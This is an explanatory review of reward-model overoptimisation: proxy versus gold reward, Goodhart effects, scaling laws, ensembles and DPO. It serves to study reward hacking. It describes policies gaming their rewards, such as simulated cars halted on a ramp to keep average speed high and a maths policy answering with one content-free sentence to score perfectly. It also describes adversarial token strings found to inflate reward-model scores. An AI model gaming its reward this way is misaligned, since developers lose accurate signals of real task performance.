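# Measuring the gap between proxy and gold reward with shifted, adversarial and synthetic tests

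## Proxy reward, gold reward and the inputs on which they are compared

After teaching a language model to continue text and imitate good answers, developers sample responses from it, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score should measure what people want from a response, such as correctness and harmlessness, but people can't judge each of the millions of responses that come up in training. Developers therefore optimise a substitute that a computer can evaluate quickly, called the *proxy reward*. The *gold reward* is the concrete measure of what people want that a particular study uses. It may be human judgment, the score of a stronger model, or an exact check such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution.

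A proxy can agree with the gold reward on nearly everything at first and still fail once a model is trained to maximize it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward under a base policy, the ordinary behaviour a designer has in mind. This excludes rewards that no designer would choose, such as the negative of the true reward, even though optimising them would also do damage. One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time and the proxy is average speed. Under typical human driving, higher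 speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the cars on average speed alone, the correlation broke down and the true reward ended up lower than under ordinary driving.

A proxy can differ from the gold label, which can itself differ from what people intended. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls true reward an idealisation and asks each study to state what its independent evaluation measures.

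### From comparisons to scores

A *policy* is the model under training or selection, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. A *reward model* is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number, r(x, y). A *process reward model* scores the individual steps of a solution, not only its final answer.

People find it hard to give a response a number and easier to say which of two responses is better, so the training data consist of pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such choices to scores:

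P(A preferred to B, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the probability to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one). A pair whose scores differ by two points has a loss of 0.13 if the model orders it correctly and 2.13 if it doesn't.

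### Optimising against the score

In *best-of-n*, the policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters stay the same. Reinforcement learning instead updates those parameters in many small steps so that the policy's responses score higher on average.

Researchers measure how far either method has moved the policy with the *KL divergence*. This is the average, over responses written by the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If the new policy always gives one response that the old policy gave once in a thousand tries, the divergence is log 1000, or 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues compute the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about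 6 nats at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000. Wahi, citing Beirami and colleagues, gives the same expression as an upper bound. Treating it as a bound is safer because if the old policy always gives the same response, picking the best of a thousand copies changes nothing and the true divergence is zero.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and they point out that a policy can drift in directions unrelated to either the proxy or the gold reward.

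In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the proxy reward, equal to β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the starting policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy that maximises this penalised objective, in which the probability of each response is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(r(x, y)/β). The exponential magnifies small scoring errors. With β at 0.1, overrating a response by half a point multiplies its odds against a correctly scored response by e⁵, about 148. Overrated responses that are rare under the starting policy can therefore become common under the optimised one, which is why the gold reward often rises at first and then falls while the proxy keeps climbing (*overoptimisation*).

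### One scale for both rewards

The *proxy-gold gap* on a distribution of prompts and responses is the average proxy reward minus the average gold reward. A positive gap means that the proxy overstates the gold reward on average. The subtraction only makes sense if both rewards have the same zero and unit, but reward scores have no inherent zero or unit.

Reward scores have no fixed zero because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between them. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every score does not change the predicted choices. Lamparth and colleagues stress that for language models, the data are consistent with a different constant for every prompt, because labellers compare responses to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons.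 A poem and a piece of code that both score 3 may therefore differ in quality.

Whether scores have a unit depends on how labellers make mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that noisy comparisons carry more information about the distance between scores than perfect ones do. If labellers err exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes, more often when two responses have close scores, then the rate of disagreement reveals how far apart the scores are. For example, a response preferred 73% of the time scores one point higher. If labellers never err, their choices reveal only the order, and a stretched version of the scores can fit those choices equally well. The result assumes unlimited data and exactly the right form of noise, which real labellers will not supply.

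Gao and colleagues faced both problems. In their experiments a large reward model stood in for the human judges and always preferred the response with the higher gold score, so the labels didn't show how much better it was. After the experiments they shifted every reward model so that the starting policy's average score was zero, scaled the gold scores to unit variance, and rescaled each proxy to fit its predicted probabilities to the gold model's on a validation set. Laidlaw and colleagues standardise both rewards by their mean and standard deviation under the base policy. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) divides each reward by the absolute size of its own starting value and calls the difference between the results the "Goodhart gap". This method is fragile for a proxy with an arbitrary zero, because dividing by a starting value that happens to be near zero inflates every later value.

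Centring rewards on one set of prompts does not centre them on another. Suppose a reward model adds 1.5 points to every answer about programming and otherwise scores perfectly. It still ranks answers to the same question correctly, but if its scores are centred on everyday prompts and it is then tested on programming prompts, the measured gap rises by 1.5 points. Centring prompt by prompt, by subtracting from each reward the average score of the starting policy's responses to that prompt, removes this offset. The spread of scores can still differ between prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons, and found that the relation between a response's score and its rank varied from prompt to prompt.

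A drawback of centring is that it removes any overstatement already present in the starting policy's reward. Wahi suggests reporting the change in the gap since the start alongside the two separate average rewards.

### Four quantities that share a name

Researchers use "gap" for at least four different things.

*Mean overstatement* is the proxy-gold gap as just defined. Gao and colleagues interpret it as the amount by which actual reward falls short of predicted reward, and as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a "proxy gap" for a single prompt and response, which becomes a mean overstatement only when averaged over a chosen set of prompts and responses. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies models for legal reasoning, reports a "Regret Gap" of 1.097. Despite its name, this is also a mean overstatement, because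 it counts the points that the policy gained on the proxy without a matching gain in true reward.

Regret in the usual sense is *gold reward lost against the best achievable*. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compare a policy optimised on the proxy with the best that the same KL budget allows under the gold reward. Nobody can compute that best policy exactly, so they train a second policy directly on the gold reward with identical settings and divide one gain by the other:

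One measure divides the change in gold reward after optimising the proxy by the change in gold reward after optimising the gold reward itself, with both changes measured from the gold reward at the start.

A value of 1 means that training on the proxy raised the gold score as much as training on the gold reward did, 0 means that it brought no improvement, and a negative value means that it left the policy worse than before. The proxy's scale does not affect the result, because the numerator and denominator both use gold scores. The method requires a gold reward cheap enough to train on, which rules out human judges in most settings.

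*Drop in ranking accuracy* is the fall in the share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly when the test moves from familiar data to new data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference in prediction quality between the training responses and the optimised policy's responses. Accuracy is popular because it needs no common scale, but it doesn't measure the size of errors or the size of the scores, and the size of the scores affects training. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, so two reward models that rank every pair the same way can produce different policies.

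The *worst case found* is the largest overstatement of gold reward that a search has found. It is a lower bound on the true worst case and depends on how thorough the search was. It also differs from the gap that will arise in training, because an optimiser favours high proxy scores. As Wahi observes, the response with the highest proxy score need not have the largest gap, since its gold reward may also be high.

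An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. One prompt has three possible responses, with gold rewards 3, 2 and 1. The starting policy produces each one a third of the time, and optimisation always returns the response with the highest proxy score.

| Proxy scores for the three responses | Mean overstatement at the start | Gold reward lost after optimisation | Pairs in the right order | Largest overstatement |
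|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 6 | 5 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 1 |

The proxy in the top row scores very badly on two measures but is harmless, because centring removes all of its error. The other two proxies match on every measure except the loss. Both put one pair in the wrong order, but only the proxy in the bottom row makes this mistake at the top of the ranking, which is where optimisation selects from.

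### Why a proxy has no single gap

In the bottom row, the mean overstatement is 0 before optimisation. After optimisation, the policy always returns the response with proxy score 3 and gold reward 2, so the mean overstatement is 1. This increase comes entirely from the change in the policy, because the proxy and the prompt stayed the same.

The mix of prompts also affects the measured gap. Suppose the gap is 0.1 on ordinary prompts and 2.0 on hard ones. If 10% of prompts are hard, the mean gap is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.29. If half are hard, it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.05, more than three and a half times as large, even though the proxy is the same. A single mean from a test set with many hard prompts is therefore a poor guide to deployment without an estimate of how common such prompts are there. Separate figures for ordinary and hard prompts are more useful because a reader can reweight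 them to match deployment. But they apply only while the policy stays fixed, since further optimisation will change both gaps.

The gap therefore depends on the proxy, the policy and the distribution of prompts. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the *audit distribution*, the fixed set of prompts and responses used to test a reward model, from the *policy-induced distribution*, which arises when a policy optimised against that reward model writes the responses. They study corrections to reward models, such as removing a preference for long answers, and construct a case in which the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the audit distribution stay fixed while the reference policy varies. The audit scores are identical throughout, but the correction succeeds with one reference policy and lowers the true reward with another. This simplified mathematical example proves that such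 failures can happen, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### Shifted prompts and shifted responses

A reward model's test data can differ from its training data in the prompts or the responses. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, use *prompt shift* for cases where the test prompts come from a different distribution, and *response shift* for cases where the prompts come from the same distribution but the responses do not. To isolate prompt shift, they trained reward models on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on comparisons of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, judged by the same labellers. For response shift, they kept the prompts of one data set, generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which had received further preference training, and had GPT-4 label the pairs.

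Optimisation causes response shift without prompt shift, because the policy's responses change while the prompts stay the same. New users cause prompt shift, and usually response shift too, because the policy responds differently to unfamiliar prompts.

Shifting the prompts can affect a reward model's accuracy differently from shifting the responses. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a small reward model and English comparisons of summaries, and machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% on the English originals, 70.3% with only the prompts translated, 65.7% with only the responses translated, and 64.4% with both. In a companion test that replaced, inserted or deleted words at random, even completely random prompts reduced accuracy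 less than the researchers expected. This may not show robustness, because in summarisation the prompt contains the text that the summary should match, and a reward model that still picks the preferred summary without that text may be judging summaries by surface features. These results come from one reward model on one task, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

A *stress distribution* is a set of prompts and responses that researchers choose because they expect the proxy to fail on it more often than on its training data. They build one by editing existing inputs, searching for new ones, or generating them with an optimised policy.

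The method that takes the least effort is to edit pairs that already have a gold label. The researcher uses a *label-preserving transformation*, a change that should not affect which response is better, so the old label can be reused for the new pair. The natural result to report is the drop in ranking accuracy. The test is valid only if the label is still correct after the edit, and LeVine and colleagues concede that this is unclear for their heaviest word changes.

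In a search, a person or a program proposes inputs, keeps those that the proxy seems to score wrongly, and tries variations on them. Existing labels do not cover these new inputs, so each candidate needs a new gold judgment. The result is the worst case found, which proves that a failure exists but does not show how often users or a training run would encounter it.

To test with an optimised policy, the researcher runs best-of-n or reinforcement learning against the proxy and scores the resulting responses with the gold reward. This measures mean overstatement directly. If the researcher also trains a second policy on the gold reward for comparison, the test measures the gold reward lost as well. The test finds only the failures that this optimiser reaches from this starting model, so the researcher has to generate and score new responses for a different starting model or training method.

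## Experiments in which a reward model stands in for human judges

Testing a proxy with an optimised policy requires a gold judgment for every new response, at many levels of optimisation and for many reward models. Paying people for that many judgments is too expensive, particularly when the effects are small. Gao and colleagues used a large, fixed reward model, called a *synthetic gold reward*, in place of human judges. This model labels the data used to train the proxy and then provides the "true" score of any response the policy generates.

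### The recipe

Gao and colleagues took their prompts and models from InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following system built on GPT-3. The starting policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on answers written by people. It wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, acting as the gold reward, scored both. The response with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred. The researchers also tried drawing labels at random, so that the lower-scoring response would sometimes be preferred, but the results were noisier.

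This gave 100,000 comparisons. The researchers held out 10% for validation and trained proxies with 3 million (3M) to 3 billion (3B) parameters on the other 90,000. They excluded two even smaller proxies because these barely beat chance and did not fit the trend.

Next they optimised the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. Finally they scored the responses with the proxy and gold rewards, then recentred and rescaled the scores to make them comparable.

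The researchers drew one large pool of responses per prompt and reused it for different values of n, because drawing fresh samples for each best-of-n estimate would be very wasteful. They sorted the pool by proxy score and computed how often each response would score highest among n responses picked at random. For example, there are six ways to pick two responses from a pool of four. The top response scores highest in three of those pairs, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none. Weighting the gold scores by 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0 and adding them gives the expected gold reward of best-of-2.

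The proxy in this design is trained on the gold model's labels, so any gap between their scores comes from the proxy. Either it had too few comparisons or parameters to reproduce the gold scores, or it was scoring responses unlike those in its training data. The design doesn't test whether the gold model agrees with people.

### The fitted laws

For small changes to a policy, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d = √KL. Two formulas fitted the curves, where R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy:

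Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are positive, and their values depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of training data. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises, and b sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The bracket in the formula then equals b, so the peak's height is b times the distance d.

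| Method | Distance at the peak | Gold gain at the peak | Distance at which the gain has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | a/(2b) | a²/(4b) | a/b |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(a/b − 1) | b·e^(a/b − 1) | e^(a/b) |

(One chart caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n. It is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Under these formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance where gold reward peaks, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses it at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near zero distance, because its slope becomes infinite there. The researchers acknowledge this but kept the formula because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

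If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n (invented values), the gold reward peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 148 samples, with a gain of 1. The gain is still 0.66 at 60,000 samples and reaches zero only at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. With constants like these, a developer using best-of-n would waste a lot of computation long before ending up with something worse than the starting policy.

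### The advance prediction

The best evidence for the best-of-n law is a prediction the researchers made before they had the data. They chose the law's formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000. This extended the range of KL divergence, calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, from 5.9 to 10.0 nats.

The law was fitted only to the data below 6 nats, and it accurately predicted the later gold scores. This supports the law more strongly than a good fit to existing data would, but the extrapolation is shorter than the sample counts suggest, because sixty times as many samples raises d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. For reinforcement learning, the researchers also fitted the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they claim a true advance prediction only for best-of-n.

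The proxy's own scores were harder to fit than the gold reward. They rise roughly linearly with d, but a straight line fitted them poorly, and fits to the early data underestimated them at larger distances. The laws therefore forecast the gold reward but not the gap between proxy and gold. Subtracting the fitted gold curve from the fitted proxy curve would tend to underestimate the gap.

The KL formula is only an upper bound, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out how far it can exceed the true divergence. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. They also showed that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 1,000, this guarantees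 an error below 0.01 nats only if every response is rarer than about one in 200 million. Long answers easily meet that condition, unlike one-word answers. The best-of-n law still describes how gold reward depends on n, since the formula only re-expresses n, but comparisons with the measured KL divergence of a trained policy are less reliable.

The laws also describe averages over many prompts, and on a single prompt the gold reward can fall and then recover. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a 12M proxy selected its top-scoring answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" from n samples. At n = 10 it selected "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it selected an answer about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it selected an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored this stranger answer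 above the sponge, which is the usual answer to the riddle.

### What moves the peak

**Size of the proxy.** With a 1.2B-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, both constants of the best-of-n law changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same *a* for every proxy, and only *b* fell with size. By the formula above, a smaller *b* means that gold reward peaks higher and after more optimisation. If the trend continues, a developer could therefore use experiments on small proxies to estimate how far a policy can be optimised against a large one before gold reward starts to fall.

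Training proxies on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though the constants varied less regularly with data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes only lowered it to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger proxies didn't need much less data than small ones to pass the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, but the researchers mention that other internal results contradict this.

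A 6B policy started with better answers than a 1.2B policy and gained less from optimisation. The gold scores of the two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gaps between proxy and gold scores were also similar. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. They compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for models that can.

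Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy but left the gold score at that distance unchanged, which widened the gap between them. The penalty acted like early stopping. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

KL divergence is a poor axis for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, but the two methods look more alike when the horizontal axis is the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it then peaked at a higher gold score.

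### Retraining the proxy between rounds

Developers often collect new comparisons on the optimised policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the benefit. If a total distance d is split into k equal rounds, and a and b stay the same in every round, each round adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k),

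so retraining adds b·d·log k to the final gold reward. The benefit grows slowly. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 b·d, and going from three to four adds 0.29 b·d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7B gold model, a 410M policy, and proxies of 70M and 160M. In each round, the gold model labelled new responses to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds, but a small amount remained after the fourth with every design, and for most designs the gains diminished after the third. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives.

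The diminishing returns fit the log k term, but the experiment didn't test the formula directly, because it didn't hold the total distance fixed. The proxies also became more robust from round to round, which conflicts with the assumption that a and b stay constant.

### Noisy labels and ensembles of proxies

The gold model in the original recipe labels every pair consistently, but human annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) therefore flipped 25% of the labels. They used openly available models, with a 1.4B-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 7M, 44M and 1.3B, and a 7B gold model trained on human preferences. The prompts and the gold model came from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback.

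They reproduced the main trends with proxy size and data, which shows that overoptimisation is not peculiar to GPT-3. But under best-of-n, they found overoptimisation hard to see without the flipped labels. They attribute this to stopping at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, which already took about 700 hours of computation on A100 GPUs for 1,000 prompts. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, a study of cheaper ensembles, found the same rise and fall under PPO with a third family of models, using a 1.3B proxy and a 6.7B gold model.

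In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), the policy and the proxy were the same size, so the decline doesn't require a policy much larger than its reward model. How far the experiment optimizes matters more, because one that stops early can miss a later decline. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), which also used a 7B gold model, stopped at n = 405, or about 5 nats. Even in that range, of the three reward models tested, the standard Bradley–Terry proxy gave its chosen responses the highest scores, while the gold model scored those responses lower than the ones the other two chose.

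Coste and colleagues then tested whether several proxies together resist optimisation better than one. They trained five on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples, and combined the scores in three ways:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores ("worst-case")
- the mean minus a constant λ times the variance of the five scores ("uncertainty-weighted")

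Suppose the five proxies score one response 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, and all score a second response 3.5. The first response has the higher mean, 4 to 3.5, because of a single high score. The worst-case rule ranks the second response higher, 3.5 to 3. The uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5 also ranks it higher, 3.5 to 2, because the variance of the first response's scores is 4.

Under best-of-n sampling, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation, while the mean still overoptimised when the labels were noisy. With the 44M proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. Under PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it entirely. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

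These rules help only where the proxies disagree. If all five overrate long answers because the training data are biased towards them, the lowest score is still too high. An ensemble that removes the gap to a synthetic gold reward may therefore be less effective against bias in the labels.

Among the five single 44M proxies of Coste and colleagues, the one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimise under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. Validation loss may therefore be an unreliable guide to how well a proxy withstands optimisation, although Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss withstand it equally well.

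### A judge model's win rate as the gold reward

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It takes the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

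r(x, y) = β·log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels when both responses answer the same prompt, so developers can train the policy directly on comparisons, using this log ratio as an implicit reward. The researchers tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions.

Researchers trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β. The gold reward was the share of 256 held-out posts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the data set. This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose KL constraint reached their highest win rate after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1B model overoptimised almost at once, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

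The effect of model size need not conflict with the finding that a larger policy does not overoptimise any less, because in these methods the policy is also the implicit reward model. A larger model therefore means a larger proxy too, and larger proxies held up better in the original experiments.

DPO can lead to overoptimisation even though training never samples responses from the policy or scores them with a reward model. To explain this, Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, with one label favouring A over B and another favouring B over A. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. A policy that splits its probability equally between them minimises the loss, but so does one that gives almost all its probability to C, which nobody has judged,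 and splits the rest equally between A and B.

The reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The data support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't determine which formula describes it.

In this design, part of a fall in gold reward could also reflect disagreement between the people who provided the training labels and GPT-4, which provided the gold judgments. The original method rules this out by taking both labels and gold scores from the same model.

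### How the peak grows with data

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes one, starting from a simplified model. In this model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the responses are suitable for any given prompt.

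With M comparisons, the data cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about the other responses, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best the policy finds the highest of the 2pM rewards, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A limit of K nats on the policy's KL divergence imposes a separate ceiling of σ√(2K). Together they give

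gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The researchers also proved that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy comes within a constant factor of this bound. The bound implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. More data raises the bound slowly. If p = 1, so that every comparison is relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ and 300,000 allow at most 5.2σ, a 37% higher bound for 500 times as much data. The bound levels off as K grows and doesn't predict the fall in gold reward, which depends on how a particular proxy fails.

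The test of the predicted growth used a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B. A 4B policy generated 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. The test varied M, the number of pairs, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, then ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 other prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain. A second test reweighted the same pools of responses by the exponential of the proxy score, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

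For the 0.6B proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and a line in log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small for a statistical test to distinguish. Lines in √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. With noisy labels, log M fitted the 0.6B results slightly better than √(log M). For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M when the labels were noiseless.

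The two curves are hard to tell apart because, over this range of M, they never differ by more than about 4% of their total rise when scaled to start and end at the same points. The experiment gives good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply and weaker evidence for the square root.

Two features of the design limit its use for planning. M grew only through new prompts, so the results don't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would do. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold reward to pick the best n, which a developer without a gold reward couldn't do. They leave tests with human preferences and with policy training to future work.

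### Familiar prompts, unfamiliar responses

These experiments usually draw their evaluation prompts from the same source as their training prompts, so they test response shift without prompt shift. Coste and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues took both sets from AlpacaFarm, and Rafailov and colleagues held out posts from the Reddit data they trained on. Aouad and colleagues kept their evaluation prompts separate, but the mix of topics was similar, with coding making up 32.5% of the training prompts and 33.6% of the evaluation prompts.

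A proxy trained without any legal questions could fail badly on them without changing any of these curves. Researchers could use the recipe to test for this with only a new set of prompts and the computation to generate and score responses, because a synthetic gold reward can score responses to any prompt. However, the gold model may also be less reliable on unfamiliar prompts.

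## Experiments in which the gold reward can be checked exactly

A gold reward model can be wrong, and a proxy that copies its mistakes will look accurate. Researchers can avoid this by choosing tasks where they can check the true outcome. A competition mathematics problem has one correct answer, a program passes or fails tests withheld from the policy, and some legal data sets give each question a yes-or-no label. In a simulator, the researcher writes the true goal as a formula and computes it.

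Checking the gold reward exactly limits these experiments to narrower tasks. An exact check of a final answer does not measure whether the explanation was clear, honest or useful, which is much of what people want from a conversation. The source of the gap also differs from that in Gao and colleagues' work, where the proxies learned from the gold model's own labels. In the experiments below, the proxy often measures something other than the gold reward, so more data would not close the gap.

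### Simulators with a written goal

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic study of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine proxies for four simulators, covering road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, others measured a different quantity, and one monitored only part of the road. They trained policies of very different sizes on the proxies and compared the policies' true rewards.

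True reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and with four of those it fell abruptly as the policy grew. In one traffic simulation, where average speed again stood in for commute time, small policies merged their cars onto a highway and slightly slowed the other drivers. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the average speed high but left the passengers stuck. Extrapolating from the small policies would not have predicted this.

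In most cases the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated across the runs of a policy that had lost true reward, so correlation gave little warning of the loss. A proxy that measures the wrong quantity can also be harmless. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger policies flew better and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. The study used small networks in simulators, so it shows that abrupt drops in true reward can happen but not where to expect them in language models.

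### Mathematics scored step by step

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models on mathematics. The Skywork models, with 1.5B and 7B parameters, estimate at each step the chance that the solution will succeed, and the last step's score is used as the score for the whole solution. A 7B Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, and the lowest step score is used instead.

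The researchers first edited existing solutions. Rewording them barely changed the scores of either 7B model. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average, but Skywork's by only 0.15. The results for solutions attached to an unrelated question are harder to interpret because the paper's text and summary statistics seem to conflict. The text describes Skywork as reliable at catching the mismatch and Qwen as poor at it, but in the statistics Skywork's score fell less on average, by 0.20 against Qwen's 0.32.

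They then used the reward models' gradients to search for strings of tokens (words or word fragments) that raise a flawed solution's score. One 100-token string raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions not used in the search. The larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

Finally, they trained a 1.5B policy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The process reward model provided the only training reward, and the known answers served as the gold reward.

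| Proxy used in training | Proxy reward reached | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | above 0.8 | at most 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7B | 1.0 | 0% |

With Qwen as the proxy, the policy ended up answering every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no mistake, so no step received a low score. Qwen had resisted the token search but failed completely here. The search could only add text to a flawed solution, so it could not produce a response with no mathematics in it.

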